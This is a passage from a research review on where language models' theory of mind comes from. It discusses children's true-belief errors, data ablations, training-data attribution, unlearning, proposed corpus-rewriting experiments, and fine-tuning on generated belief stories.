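Children provide a partial parallel. Several laboratories have found that once children pass false belief tasks, at about four, they begin to fail the true belief controls, and they recover only between about eight and ten (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025, *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*). One explanation is that they use a rule such as "she can't see it, so she doesn't know where it is, so she'll look in the wrong place". In most of these controls, the character leaves and comes back before the question, as David does. The other explanation is that the question confuses them, because people normally ask about someone's belief when that person could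 be wrong. When the answer is obvious, children may look for a hidden mistake.

Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven. The children passed both kinds of task when the true belief tasks avoided these problems, including in a condition where only the second explanation predicted success. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a 2026 reply to a critic of this work, accepts that the factors behind both explanations affect children's answers but argues that the rule about seeing cannot explain the children's success in that condition.

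A rule about seeing cannot fully explain the models' errors either. David leaves and returns in every true belief story, yet the larger OLMo 2 models did much worse when the ending used "thinks". But the second explanation does not fit the models perfectly. It predicts that a question about where someone will look should also confuse children, whereas OLMo 2 responded to the verb in particular and did well on true beliefs when the ending described an action.

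The two readings of the models' behaviour are compatible. If speakers say "thinks" when "knows" would be wrong, their choices leave a statistical pattern in text, which a model can learn without representing why speakers make those choices. Models may also combine theory of mind with reasoning about what speakers mean. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use shared internal mechanisms for both.

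For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the errors about the mover are evidence for an association. A reader who thinks about the narrator's choice of words has no reason to conclude that Marta is wrong about where she has just put the wine. The model's answers tended toward that conclusion anyway, which suggests that the verb's effect on them depended too little on what the story had established.

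An experiment could separate the readings by changing what the speaker knows. Suppose a neighbour who doesn't know where the wine is says, "David thinks it's in the garage." This neighbour could not have said "knows", so the choice of "thinks" gives no hint that David is wrong. A model that takes the speaker's knowledge into account should be less likely to treat David's belief as false than it is with an all-knowing narrator, while a model that has only a fixed association between "thinks" and false belief should be just as likely to. Testing more verbs would also help. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used only two and suggest adding "believe" and "assume".

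### What this implies about training text

The OLMo 2 models showed the effect at the end of pretraining, before anyone had trained them on instructions or rewarded their answers, so they must have learned it from their pretraining text. This is good evidence that models learn how writers use mental-state words and that what they learn affects their answers about beliefs.

The three studies do not show whether a corpus with fewer words like "thinks" would produce a better or worse theory of mind, because they changed the last sentence of a test passage and not the training text. The sentences that teach a model to associate "thinks" with mistakes may also teach it how beliefs follow from events. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the bias grew during the same part of pretraining in which the model became better at using what characters saw. Some of the same text could have caused both changes,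 in which case removing it would remove both the bias and the ability. Different text could also have caused each change.

The bias need not cause many errors. People are about as sensitive to the verb as the median model, but they still answer most questions correctly because they respond more strongly to what the character saw. A model could improve by getting better at tracking what the character saw, even if it stayed just as sensitive to "thinks".

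These results also don't show that adding more sentences about beliefs would help. In *The Alignment Formula*, Zgreabăn (2024) fine-tuned small question-answering models on questions that contained complement clauses or pronouns. The models got better at answering ordinary questions but not questions about false beliefs. They were much weaker than current models and were trained on questions about factual passages rather than stories, so this is only slight evidence against the idea that simply adding such sentences helps.

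A model trained on text that rarely uses "thinks" could fail a question containing the word because it has not learned what it means, even if it can predict where a character will go. Experiments that vary the training text would compare models more fairly if they used endings that describe an action and included both true and false beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on a corpus without stories in the Sally-Anne format. If the bias disappeared, that would mean models learn it from those stories rather than from the everyday use of "thinks". If it remained, the model must have learned it from the novels, news reports and conversations in which people say what others think.

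## Removing fiction and tracing social reasoning to its sources

The experiments with David and Marta change the last sentence of a test story, so they show what a model has learned but not which text it learned that from. Researchers have looked for that text by training models with and without novels, by estimating which documents influenced a trained model's answers, and by making trained models forget some of their training text. None of these methods separates the effect of stated mental states from the effect of the scenes around them, so the results mostly concern whether text about people affects theory of mind at all.

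### Training with and without novels

To see what novels contribute, Roland and So ran a data ablation, which compares models trained with and without some kind of text. They used BERT, an early language model from Google that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained two versions on 2 billion words each. One version got only Wikipedia, while the other got 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words from novels. They then hid words in articles and novels that they had kept out of the training text, and counted how often each version guessed right:

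| Training text | Correct guesses in new novels | Correct guesses in new Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 54% | 65% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 66% | 63% |

Adding novels also roughly doubled the probability that the model typically gave to the right word in a novel.

This is unsurprising, because models usually do best on text that resembles their training text. More interestingly, novels also improved some of the guesses on Wikipedia, although the second version had trained on 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia. Guesses improved reliably for around 30 words, including "you", "she", "him", "eyes", "say", "could", "know" and "want". They got worse for names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so a model that predicts pronouns well has become better at following people through a passage.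 The list also includes "scorer" and the pound sign, so some of the improvements probably have nothing to do with people.

A model has to keep track of Anna to work out what she believes, but keeping track of her is not enough. Better guesses at "know" and "want" are also weak evidence, because a model can often tell where these words belong from grammar alone, as in "I don't ___ what to say". "Think" and "believe", the verbs most relevant to false beliefs, are not on the list. Roland and So did not test either version's theory of mind.

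They also looked for the passages in new novels where training on fiction had helped most, taking one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or a tense moment. In one, a man clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue". This sentence states both a behaviour and the desire behind it, so a model could learn from it how the two are related. But the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the clenched jaw, the stated desire or just the vocabulary of romance novels.

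Fiction did worse in a larger ablation. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors whose work trains language models, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) further trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on different collections of copyrighted text. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, they report that adding books and newspapers tended to improve the scores, but adding fiction seemed to lower them.

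However, the 28 tasks covered skills such as translation, summarising, grammar and general knowledge. The closest to social reasoning was a Norwegian version of a general commonsense quiz. Training also ran for the same number of steps on every collection, and the fiction collection had less than half as many words as the non-fiction one, so the model probably went through the fiction more than twice as often as the non-fiction. The study suggests that extra fiction can make a model worse at other skills, but it did not test theory of mind.

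Stories did better in an older comparison. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) tested small models, each trained on one collection of text, on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models trained on books from Project Gutenberg beat those trained on news or general web pages, and models trained on a collection called STORIES did better still. Models trained on a mixture of all the collections did best. Some of these questions depend on what a person wants or knows, but others depend on physical facts, such as which object is too big to fit inside another.

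### How attribution works

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) started from a finished model and worked backwards to its training text. They used the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. Its developers have published the training text, about 1.26 billion different documents.

Training-data attribution estimates how much given training documents influence a model's answers. The version here relies on gradients. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how training on that text would change the model. The calculation has four steps:

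1. Compute the gradient of a training document.
2. Compute the gradient of a test question together with its correct answer.
3. Compress both lists and scale them to the same length, so that a document doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large.
4. Multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

Training on the document would push the model towards the correct answer if the total is positive and away from it if the total is negative. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the question's gradient is (0.8, 0.6). A document with gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it strongly supports the answer. A document with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) scores −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28.

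Scores for single documents are unreliable, so Matlin and colleagues averaged them over groups. They used software to sort web documents into 576 bins, each combining one of 24 topics, such as Health or Social Life, with one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Q&A Forum. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in total, and averaged their scores. For each benchmark, they rescaled the bin averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a bin that scores +2 is two standard deviations more supportive than the average bin.

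### What supports answers to social questions

Matlin and colleagues compared four multiple-choice benchmarks. They used SocialIQA to measure social reasoning and ARC-Challenge to measure reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks used questions from MMLU, a large collection. One tested knowledge of the social sciences, and the other tested knowledge of science, technology and mathematics.

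*SocialIQA* (2019) introduced the first of these, a set of more than 38,000 questions about everyday social situations. In an example from *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small lift, and the model must choose whether Tracy did this to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the lift, or to flirt. Choosing a plausible intention is part of theory of mind, but nobody in the story holds a false belief, and the word "accidentally" gives away most of the answer.

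The bins that supported SocialIQA differed from those that supported the other three benchmarks. Across the 576 bins, its scores had correlations of only 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22 with theirs, an average of 0.12. The other three correlated much more strongly with one another. The paper gives the range of their correlations as 0.53 to 0.86 in some places and 0.76 to 0.86 in others, both well above SocialIQA's. Only the wider range is consistent with the paper's statement that the average correlation among the three is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average with them, which puts it at about 0.64.

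On average, documents about Literature and Social Life supported SocialIQA but counted against the other three benchmarks. Documentation, such as technical manuals, gave those three their strongest support. The SocialIQA result looks like good evidence that training on text about people teaches social reasoning, and perhaps that training on fiction does.

The evidence for fiction is weak, however, because the Literature topic covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and the humanities, not just fiction. Short stories, novel chapters and poems fall under the Creative Writing format, whose average influence on SocialIQA was close to zero. The bin that combines Literature with Creative Writing is the third largest in the corpus, with about 47 billion tokens, but it is not among the 20 bins that support SocialIQA most.

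The most supportive bin is an odd combination of Literature and Customer Support. Matlin and colleagues describe it as short, conversational questions and answers from book clubs, averaging 245 words. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, far above any other bin, although it contains only about 34,000 of the corpus's documents.

This bin accounts for most of the Literature result. Literature's average was 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, the largest such gap of any topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the bin's ARC-Challenge score as −1.92. Each topic's average covers 24 formats, so this bin contributes (16.0 + 1.92)/24, or about 0.75, to the gap, and the other 23 formats together contribute about 0.16. Without this bin, Literature would fall well behind Education & Jobs, which has a gap of 0.48.

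The bin may still contain something useful, since it supported the questions that the model answered correctly (+17.6) much more than those it got wrong (+4.5). But short questions and answers look like a quiz, so the bin's format may matter as much as its content.

The finding about Social Life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, is firmer than the one about Literature. The Social Life average was 0.59 higher for SocialIQA than for the other three benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.85. The Literature average was 1.09 higher, but its interval was wider, from 0.01 to 2.94.

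These averages compare equal-sized samples from each bin, regardless of the bin's size, so they don't measure how much each kind of text contributed to the model in total. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by token count, the largest contributions to SocialIQA came from technical text and tutorials. The results so far also come from only one model. The team has begun to repeat the analysis on two others, but the project page lists that work as unfinished.

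### Mental-state words in the influential text

Matlin and colleagues also counted mental-state words in each bin, and they traced the influences on several theory-of-mind benchmarks. These two analyses come closest to the question of whether explicit mental-state text helps. The table gives the average number of mental-state words in the 20 most supportive bins for each benchmark, counting every bin equally:

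| Benchmark | Mental-state words per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 4.5 |
| SimpleToM, questions about mental states | 2.7 |
| NegotiationToM, questions about desires and beliefs | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 |
| ToMBench | 1.3 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 1.2 |
| Average for all the sampled text | 5.1 |

Text that supports SocialIQA names mental states about three times as often as text that supports the science and social science questions, a contrast Matlin and colleagues emphasise. But that rate is still slightly below the average for the sampled text, so the text that supports SocialIQA is not unusually rich in mental-state words.

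The SocialIQA average also combines two different groups of text. Half of the 20 bins contain conversational or personal text, with about 7.5 mental-state words per 1,000, while the other half contain mostly manuals, legal notices and tables of data, with about 1.5. Questions and answers about social life have the highest rate, 15.6. People there ask strangers for advice about partners, parents and friends, and tend to say outright what they want and what they think the other person meant. If explicit mental-state text does teach models about minds, much of that text may come from advice forums rather than novels.

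Of the 20 bins that most support ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, 19 consist of documentation, academic writing, legal notices or structured data. The top bin is documentation about health. Legal notices seem unlikely to teach a model about false beliefs. Many of these bins also support the science benchmarks, so Matlin and colleagues treat them as generally helpful rather than as a source of social skills. They may help with skills that all the tests require, such as careful reading or choosing among fixed answers.

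These counts don't show whether the words themselves had any effect. Word lists also miss implied mental states, although a bin of manuals probably contains few of them.

SimpleToM includes different kinds of questions about the same stories. OLMo 3 got 68.5% of the questions about characters' mental states right, where guessing would score 50%, but only 49.3% of those about predicting behaviour and 45.6% of those about judging it. So this model could often identify a mental state but could not use it to predict an action, like the larger models that failed to work out what Mark would do about his missing dog.

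Matlin and colleagues use the questions about behaviour and its judgement only as a control, because the model scores no better than chance on them and so has no skill to trace. The most supportive bins for these questions contained more personal text, such as reviews, personal profiles and creative writing, with 4.9 mental-state words per 1,000, but this does not show that the model needs more of such text to predict behaviour.

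### Making a model forget

A high attribution score means a document would push the model in a helpful direction, but the model's ability may not depend on that document. To test for dependence, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen documents less probable while keeping other text as probable as before.

They worked through the 24 topics one at a time. For each topic, they made the base model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark. They then started again from the original model and made it forget 200 random documents from the same topic. Repeating this three times gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark:

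| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting influential documents, in percentage points (median) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The model scored 80.3% on SocialIQA before forgetting anything, so the effect is small, but it is reliable. Attribution picked out documents that matter more for SocialIQA than others on the same topic. It failed for ARC-Challenge, where forgetting the documents it picked out did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones.

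SocialIQA may be easy to damage, though. In a separate test, the team made the model forget text chosen for its influence on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by only 0.3 points on average, while accuracy on SocialIQA fell by 1.8. Forgetting random documents from the whole corpus also hurt SocialIQA about as much as forgetting documents from a single topic usually did. The choice of documents within a topic made a measurable difference, but a drop in SocialIQA accuracy does not by itself show that the forgotten text was about people.

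### Hints, faux pas and false beliefs

Matlin and colleagues ran one unlearning test on theory of mind itself. They made the model forget text from each topic in turn, then tested it on parts of ToMBench. Three of these parts cover hints, faux pas (remarks that accidentally embarrass or hurt someone) and the Strange Stories. They test whether a model understands what people mean or how someone else will take a remark.

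Forgetting text about Social Life hurt performance on these three parts far more than forgetting a typical topic did. By the study's main scoring method, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points more than in a control run (95% confidence interval: 4 to 21). A second method gave a drop of 24 points. Forgetting text about science and technology had almost no effect on the same questions. Forgetting Social Life text had no clear effect on first-order false belief questions, such as where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

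This is the most direct evidence so far that a particular kind of training text supports part of theory of mind. It also suggests that different parts depend on different kinds of text. Recognising a hint or a faux pas requires knowledge of how people usually talk to each other and what offends them, and discussions of family and friends contain many examples of both. Predicting where Maxi will look mainly requires tracking who saw what, which a model could learn from many kinds of text, including detective stories and news reports.

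The result rests on only nine measurements, three for each part of the test, and performance fell in eight of them. The base model's scores on several parts of ToMBench had also saturated, which makes damage harder to detect. The false belief result could therefore mean that the model's ability does not depend on Social Life text, or that the test was too insensitive to detect the dependence.

Attribution also failed to predict which topics were most damaging to forget. Social Life was the most damaging but ranked only in the middle for attribution, and the two rankings were unrelated across the 24 topics. This is a good reason to be cautious about the long list of manuals and legal notices that attribution linked to ToMBench.

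Even if the Social Life result holds up, stated mental states may not explain it. A post about a quarrel that says "I think she was jealous" also describes who said what and who apologised, and the model lost both kinds of information at once.

### Forgetting is not the same as never learning

Unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the chosen text, but it can remove too much. Matlin and colleagues' procedure normally stops when the model predicts the forgotten documents no better than shuffled versions of them. A model that had never trained on a particular novel would still predict it much better than a jumble of its words, because it would have learned English and how stories usually go from other texts. To reach that point, the model may have to lose some of this general knowledge too.

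The damage can also spread to related text. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, made Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, forget Wikipedia's articles on mathematics. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict:

| Wikipedia articles on | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
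|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 |

Zhao and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that the method works, because performance fell most in the subjects closest to mathematics. But the pattern complicates the study of social reasoning. A model that forgets relationship advice may also become worse at dialogue in novels, so researchers cannot be sure which text a lost ability depended on.

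Unlearning can also understate how much a kind of text matters. If the forget set has 200 documents and the corpus has more than a billion, the model has also trained on many similar documents outside the set. A null result may simply be because those documents were enough to preserve the ability.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of making Llama 2 forget books. They single out books as having unusually broad influence, affecting how well the model understood texts, answered questions about the world, handled long passages and did in exams. These abilities are too general for the results to show whether books matter for social reasoning in particular.

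The result is also weak evidence about fiction, because the books include non-fiction as well as novels. Meta has not published Llama 2's training text, so Zhao and colleagues used a public imitation of an earlier Llama model's corpus.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the documents that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on now. For example, a model that has already trained on millions of posts about relationships might improve little at theory of mind with another thousand, even if the earlier ones helped a lot. To learn whether such posts help because they state what people think, a researcher would need to rewrite the sentences that describe thoughts and leave the events unchanged.

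## Rewriting training text to isolate the effect

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewrites a pretraining corpus in this way. In 2025, Hu and colleagues suggested a simpler experiment and credited the idea to the psychologist Michael Frank. Researchers would train models on corpora with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then compare the models' theory of mind.

Researchers already use this method to study grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls it filtered corpus training. One filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys on the hook are Anna's". A model trained on the remaining text can prefer "are" to "is" in such a sentence only if it has learned subject-verb agreement from other kinds of sentences. A filter for "know" and "believe" would be less precise, because verbs alone don't reliably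 identify which sentences state a belief.

### The closest experiment so far

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training text that makes a belief easier or harder to infer. They fine-tuned models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reactions from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or lovable. The researchers trained each model on reactions reflecting a single belief, then tested it on multiple-choice questions with one option per belief. In ten models, the share of answers matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%.

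The team then rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each reaction, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on either the easier or the harder half. Training on the harder half shifted the model's answers 4.3 points less. The effect was smaller throughout, but the same proportion of it carried over to new kinds of question.

This suggests that models learn somewhat more from text that makes a belief easy to infer, but still learn from text that doesn't. It is only weak evidence about stated beliefs, because words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions, so even the easier half mostly left it implicit. The two halves also contained different sentences. The study measured which beliefs the models expressed as their own, not how well they work out what someone else believes.

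Another comparison kept the same sentences but changed who they were attributed to. The model's answers about itself shifted by 22.0 points when the reactions were its own replies, and still shifted by 16.5 points when the text presented them as "Sam thought: ...". A study of stated beliefs should therefore check whether training a model on "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" makes it more likely to answer that the keys really are there.

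### Why removing documents is not enough

The documents that state mental states most often also differ from others in many other ways, so removing them from the training data would not isolate the effect of those statements. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training corpus, on 12 features of narrative. Text that focused on characters' thoughts also tended to focus on their emotions and to follow one character's perspective, with an average correlation of 0.75. Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books scored high on perspective and conflict but low on how firmly they place events in time, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern.

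Removing Reddit would therefore remove stated thoughts along with quarrels, slang and a lot of conversation. It would also change the average document length. Any of these changes could affect the model's theory of mind.

Comparing documents within Reddit would be better, since its posts vary in these features about as much as the whole sample does. But the scores do not cleanly separate explicit from implicit mental states. The emotion score, for example, counts trembling hands as well as named feelings, so Johnson and colleagues' software is more useful for finding stories about minds than for sorting them by how explicitly they describe mental states.

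### A recipe for changing part of the training text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a way to change a small part of a model's training text and measure the effect. It requires the training text in its original order, and checkpoints that include the state of the training algorithm. OLMo 2's developers have published both. The recipe has five steps:

1. Select test questions that show the behaviour of interest at a known point in training. For facts, these could be questions that the model first answers correctly at one checkpoint and continues to answer correctly afterward.
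2. Search the text just before that checkpoint for documents that might have taught the model the answers.
3. Modify those documents, either by editing a few words or by replacing them entirely.
4. Go back to the previous checkpoint and retrain on the modified text, with everything else in the original order.
5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the original text.

The last step needs a comparison model because repeating the same stretch of training on the same text gave different results. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to the way training runs across many processors. In their multiple-choice experiments, they selected questions that the models had learned to answer by a given checkpoint. When they reran training on unchanged text, the models got only 78% to 90% of these questions right.

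### What the recipe showed about facts

The first experiments used simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents mentioning both "Paris" and "France" that OLMo 2 was trained on shortly before it learned the fact, and did the same for many other pairs. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points higher than always choosing the most common answer would achieve. Learning disappeared completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

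Many exam questions contain no pair of names to search for, so the team also tried two search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a question and its answer, while DPR uses trained models to estimate relevance. These are the percentages correct for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2:

| Change to the training text | Test | Text unchanged | Documents chosen by BM25 | Documents chosen by DPR |
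|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents removed | MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| | SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| Relevant documents added | MMLU | 13.6 | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| | OpenBookQA | 14.9 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| | SciQ | 11.9 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The scores in the lower half start below 25%, which is what random guessing would get, because the team chose questions the model had not yet learned to answer.

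The searches also found many irrelevant documents. GPT-5 classified only 10% to 61% of the top matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. For a question about how squeezing a balloon affects its density, one match described a home-made musical instrument that included a balloon.

Finding the right documents would be harder for beliefs than for facts like France's capital, which a model may well learn from a document that mentions Paris and France. A document that mentions wine and a garage is unlikely to teach it anything about false beliefs, so a researcher would have to search for scenes in which someone misses a change and then acts. Johnson and colleagues' software could find passages with characters and events, and a language model could check who saw what.

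### Four versions of the same stories

Researchers could then edit the matching stories instead of replacing them, which would preserve the topic, dialogue and events. A suitable design has four versions of each story. In this example, every version begins "Anna put her keys in the drawer and went for a run. Ben moved them to the hook." and ends "Anna came in and opened the drawer."

| Version | Text in the middle |
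|---|---|
| Unaltered | "Anna thought they were still in the drawer." |
| Mental states deleted | None |
| Mental states added | "Anna thought they were still in the drawer. Ben thought they were on the hook." |
| Physical facts added | "There was only a torch left in the drawer. The hook was beside the door." |

The last two versions each add 15 words to the version without mental states, and each mentions the drawer and the hook once. They differ only in whether the added words describe minds, so comparing them is the main test. Comparing the first two versions would show what models learn from the mental states that writers choose to mention. But these versions differ in length, so the experimenter would need to pad the shorter one with unrelated text.

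The added sentences need to use "thought" for both true and false beliefs, even though "Ben knew they were on the hook" would be more natural than "Ben thought they were on the hook" when Ben is right. If the sentences used "knew" for true beliefs and "thought" for false ones, the verb alone would reveal which beliefs were false. To avoid reporting bias, the added sentences also need to include true beliefs as often as they occur in the stories.

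### Tests and predictions

The main test could use the 192 passages about David's wine and similar objects, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not find in the training data of OLMo 2 or OLMo 3.

A second test should use a different format, in case the models only improve on stories like these. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) built StorySim, a program that generates new stories from a plan of who is where and what happens. Its questions can cover beliefs, goals and preferences, as well as the facts of the scene. Most of the models tested did better on the factual questions than on those about minds, and questions about goals were the hardest.

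Test stories should also vary which location is more usual for the object. Hu and colleagues give the example of Anne, who leaves her fork in the kitchen before Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because that is where people keep forks.

The table shows how a model trained on added mental states should compare with one trained on added physical facts, depending on what stated beliefs teach:

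| What stated beliefs teach | Questions ending with an action | Questions ending with "thinks" | New format, no mental verbs | Scene facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How beliefs follow from events | Better | Better | Better | Same |
| Only how writers use "thinks" | Same | Better on true or false beliefs, worse on the other | Same | Same |
| To depend on a stated belief | Worse | Same or better | Worse | Same |
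| To follow scenes more closely | Better | Better | Better | Better |

For the belief questions, improvement should mean a larger difference in log-odds between false-belief and true-belief passages, so that a general preference for one location doesn't count as progress. If both kinds of added sentence help equally compared with adding nothing, the benefit probably comes from the extra words or from repeating the locations.

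Small effects would be easy to miss. In Nadkarni and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, accuracy typically varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With that much variation and five runs of each version, two versions would have to differ by about 4.4 points in average accuracy to pass a conventional test of significance.

### Who writes the added sentences

Rewriting a large corpus is affordable only if another language model does it. To write "Anna thought they were still in the drawer", that model has to infer what Anna believes. The model in the experiment then trains on the inferences of a more capable model, so a gain might show only that expert labels help. The rewriting model's inferences could also end up in the control text. For example, "The hook was out of sight from the path" states a physical fact but is also evidence about what Anna knows.

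A program such as StorySim avoids this problem because it can record who saw each event and use a fixed rule to state what each character believes. But the stories are simple and repetitive, so a model might learn the rule without getting better at understanding ordinary fiction.

Dialogue offers another option. *ToMATO* (2025) describes conversations between language models in which each turn is a bracketed thought followed by a spoken line, and neither speaker can see the other's thoughts. A program can delete the thoughts and leave every spoken word unchanged.

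A model could mark the thoughts in existing novels without writing new text. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) prompts a model to quote characters' thoughts word for word. A program could then find those quotes in the novel and delete them. But the prompt is limited to internal monologues of at least two sentences and excludes narration, so it would miss "She thought the keys were in the drawer".

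Deleting sentences can also damage a story. For example, a story might read, "Ben moved the keys to the hook. Anna came in and thought they were still in the drawer. She opened it." Without the middle sentence, "she" refers to no one and "it" seems to mean the hook. Training on many such damaged stories could by itself make a model do worse. The experimenter could measure this effect with a fifth version that deletes an equal number of sentences about physical facts.

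### Which model to retrain

Training a small model from scratch lets the experimenter control all of its training text. It can also take little compute, since *TinyStories* (2023) showed that very small models trained on simple synthetic stories can write several paragraphs of fluent text. But a fluent model can still answer belief questions at chance, and if models trained on all four versions do so, the experiment cannot show which version is best. In 2025, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed for each from-scratch experiment by running several in a single training run of OLMo 2. However, they used the one-billion-parameter size, which showed no clear improvement on the belief task in Rivière and colleagues' study.

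The larger OLMo 2 models improved late in the first stage of pretraining, so an experimenter could start from a checkpoint just before the improvement. But by then the models have read so much about beliefs that a short run on rewritten stories may change little. Even with facts, which the models learned within the first few thousand training steps, removing documents from the latest stretch of text left much of the learning intact.

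Adding stated beliefs may have a clearer effect than deleting them. When BM25 chose the documents, adding text changed the seven-billion-parameter model's scores more than removing text did on all three tests, but the opposite was true of the one-billion-parameter model. Introducing the rewritten text late in training would show what more stated beliefs add once a model has already learned how people use "thinks". To find out how models first learn that beliefs can be false, researchers would have to control the text from the start of training, in a model large enough to learn this.

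## Fine-tuning models on stories with stated beliefs

Rewriting a pretraining corpus is expensive, so several teams have instead fine-tuned pretrained models on short stories about beliefs. A typical training example contains a story, a question about what a character believes, and the right answer. If Anna leaves her keys in the drawer and Ben moves them to the hook during her run, the question might be "Where does Anna think the keys are?" and the answer "the drawer". Some datasets also include written reasoning or a character's private thoughts.

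In most of these examples, the belief is stated in the answer, not in the story. The model is trained to infer beliefs from events, but gets little training in using a stated belief to predict what happens next. These experiments can therefore show whether training a model to state beliefs helps it, but not whether it would learn the same thing from novels that state characters' beliefs.

The two main ways to train on such examples are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the right answer and makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The model usually writes out its reasoning first, but the program checks only the final answer and the format of the response.

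In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had their models write 16 responses to each question. A correct response scored 3 points, a wrong one −1, and one in the wrong format −3. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and the other 12 are wrong but properly formatted. The average score is (4 × 3 − 12)/16 = 0, so training makes the 4 correct responses, which score above it, more probable and the 12 wrong ones less probable. Training also reinforces any bad reasoning in the correct responses.

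### Hard stories written by a program

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that writes stories as lists of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After each action, the program updates a record of what every character believes, which it uses to determine the right answers. A human check agreed with 99 of 100 answers. Characters can also get distracted or watch in secret. For example, Beth might salt an apple while Diane secretly watches, and a question might be whether Anne thinks Charles knows that the apple is salted.

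The program searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. On the hardest types it found, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. A language model can then rewrite a story's list of actions as natural prose. This raised accuracy by about 12 points, and Sclar and colleagues say one key reason was that the rewriting sometimes made characters' mental states more explicit.

They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 79,700 examples, some as lists of actions and some as prose, and tested it on five older benchmarks:

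| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, out of 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The model improved most on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories also consist of people entering rooms and moving objects. It improved less on OpenToM, which uses longer narratives, and not at all on FANToM, which uses conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, since those conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training examples had at most 300.

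Another of their experiments gives better evidence of what the model learned. They trained five models on 85,000 examples each, varying the share of stories that required theory of mind from none to all. A story required it if the answer to at least one question depended on which character the question was about. Only models trained on a high share of such stories did well on ToMi. All five models were trained on the same question format, so learning the format alone was not enough to do well.

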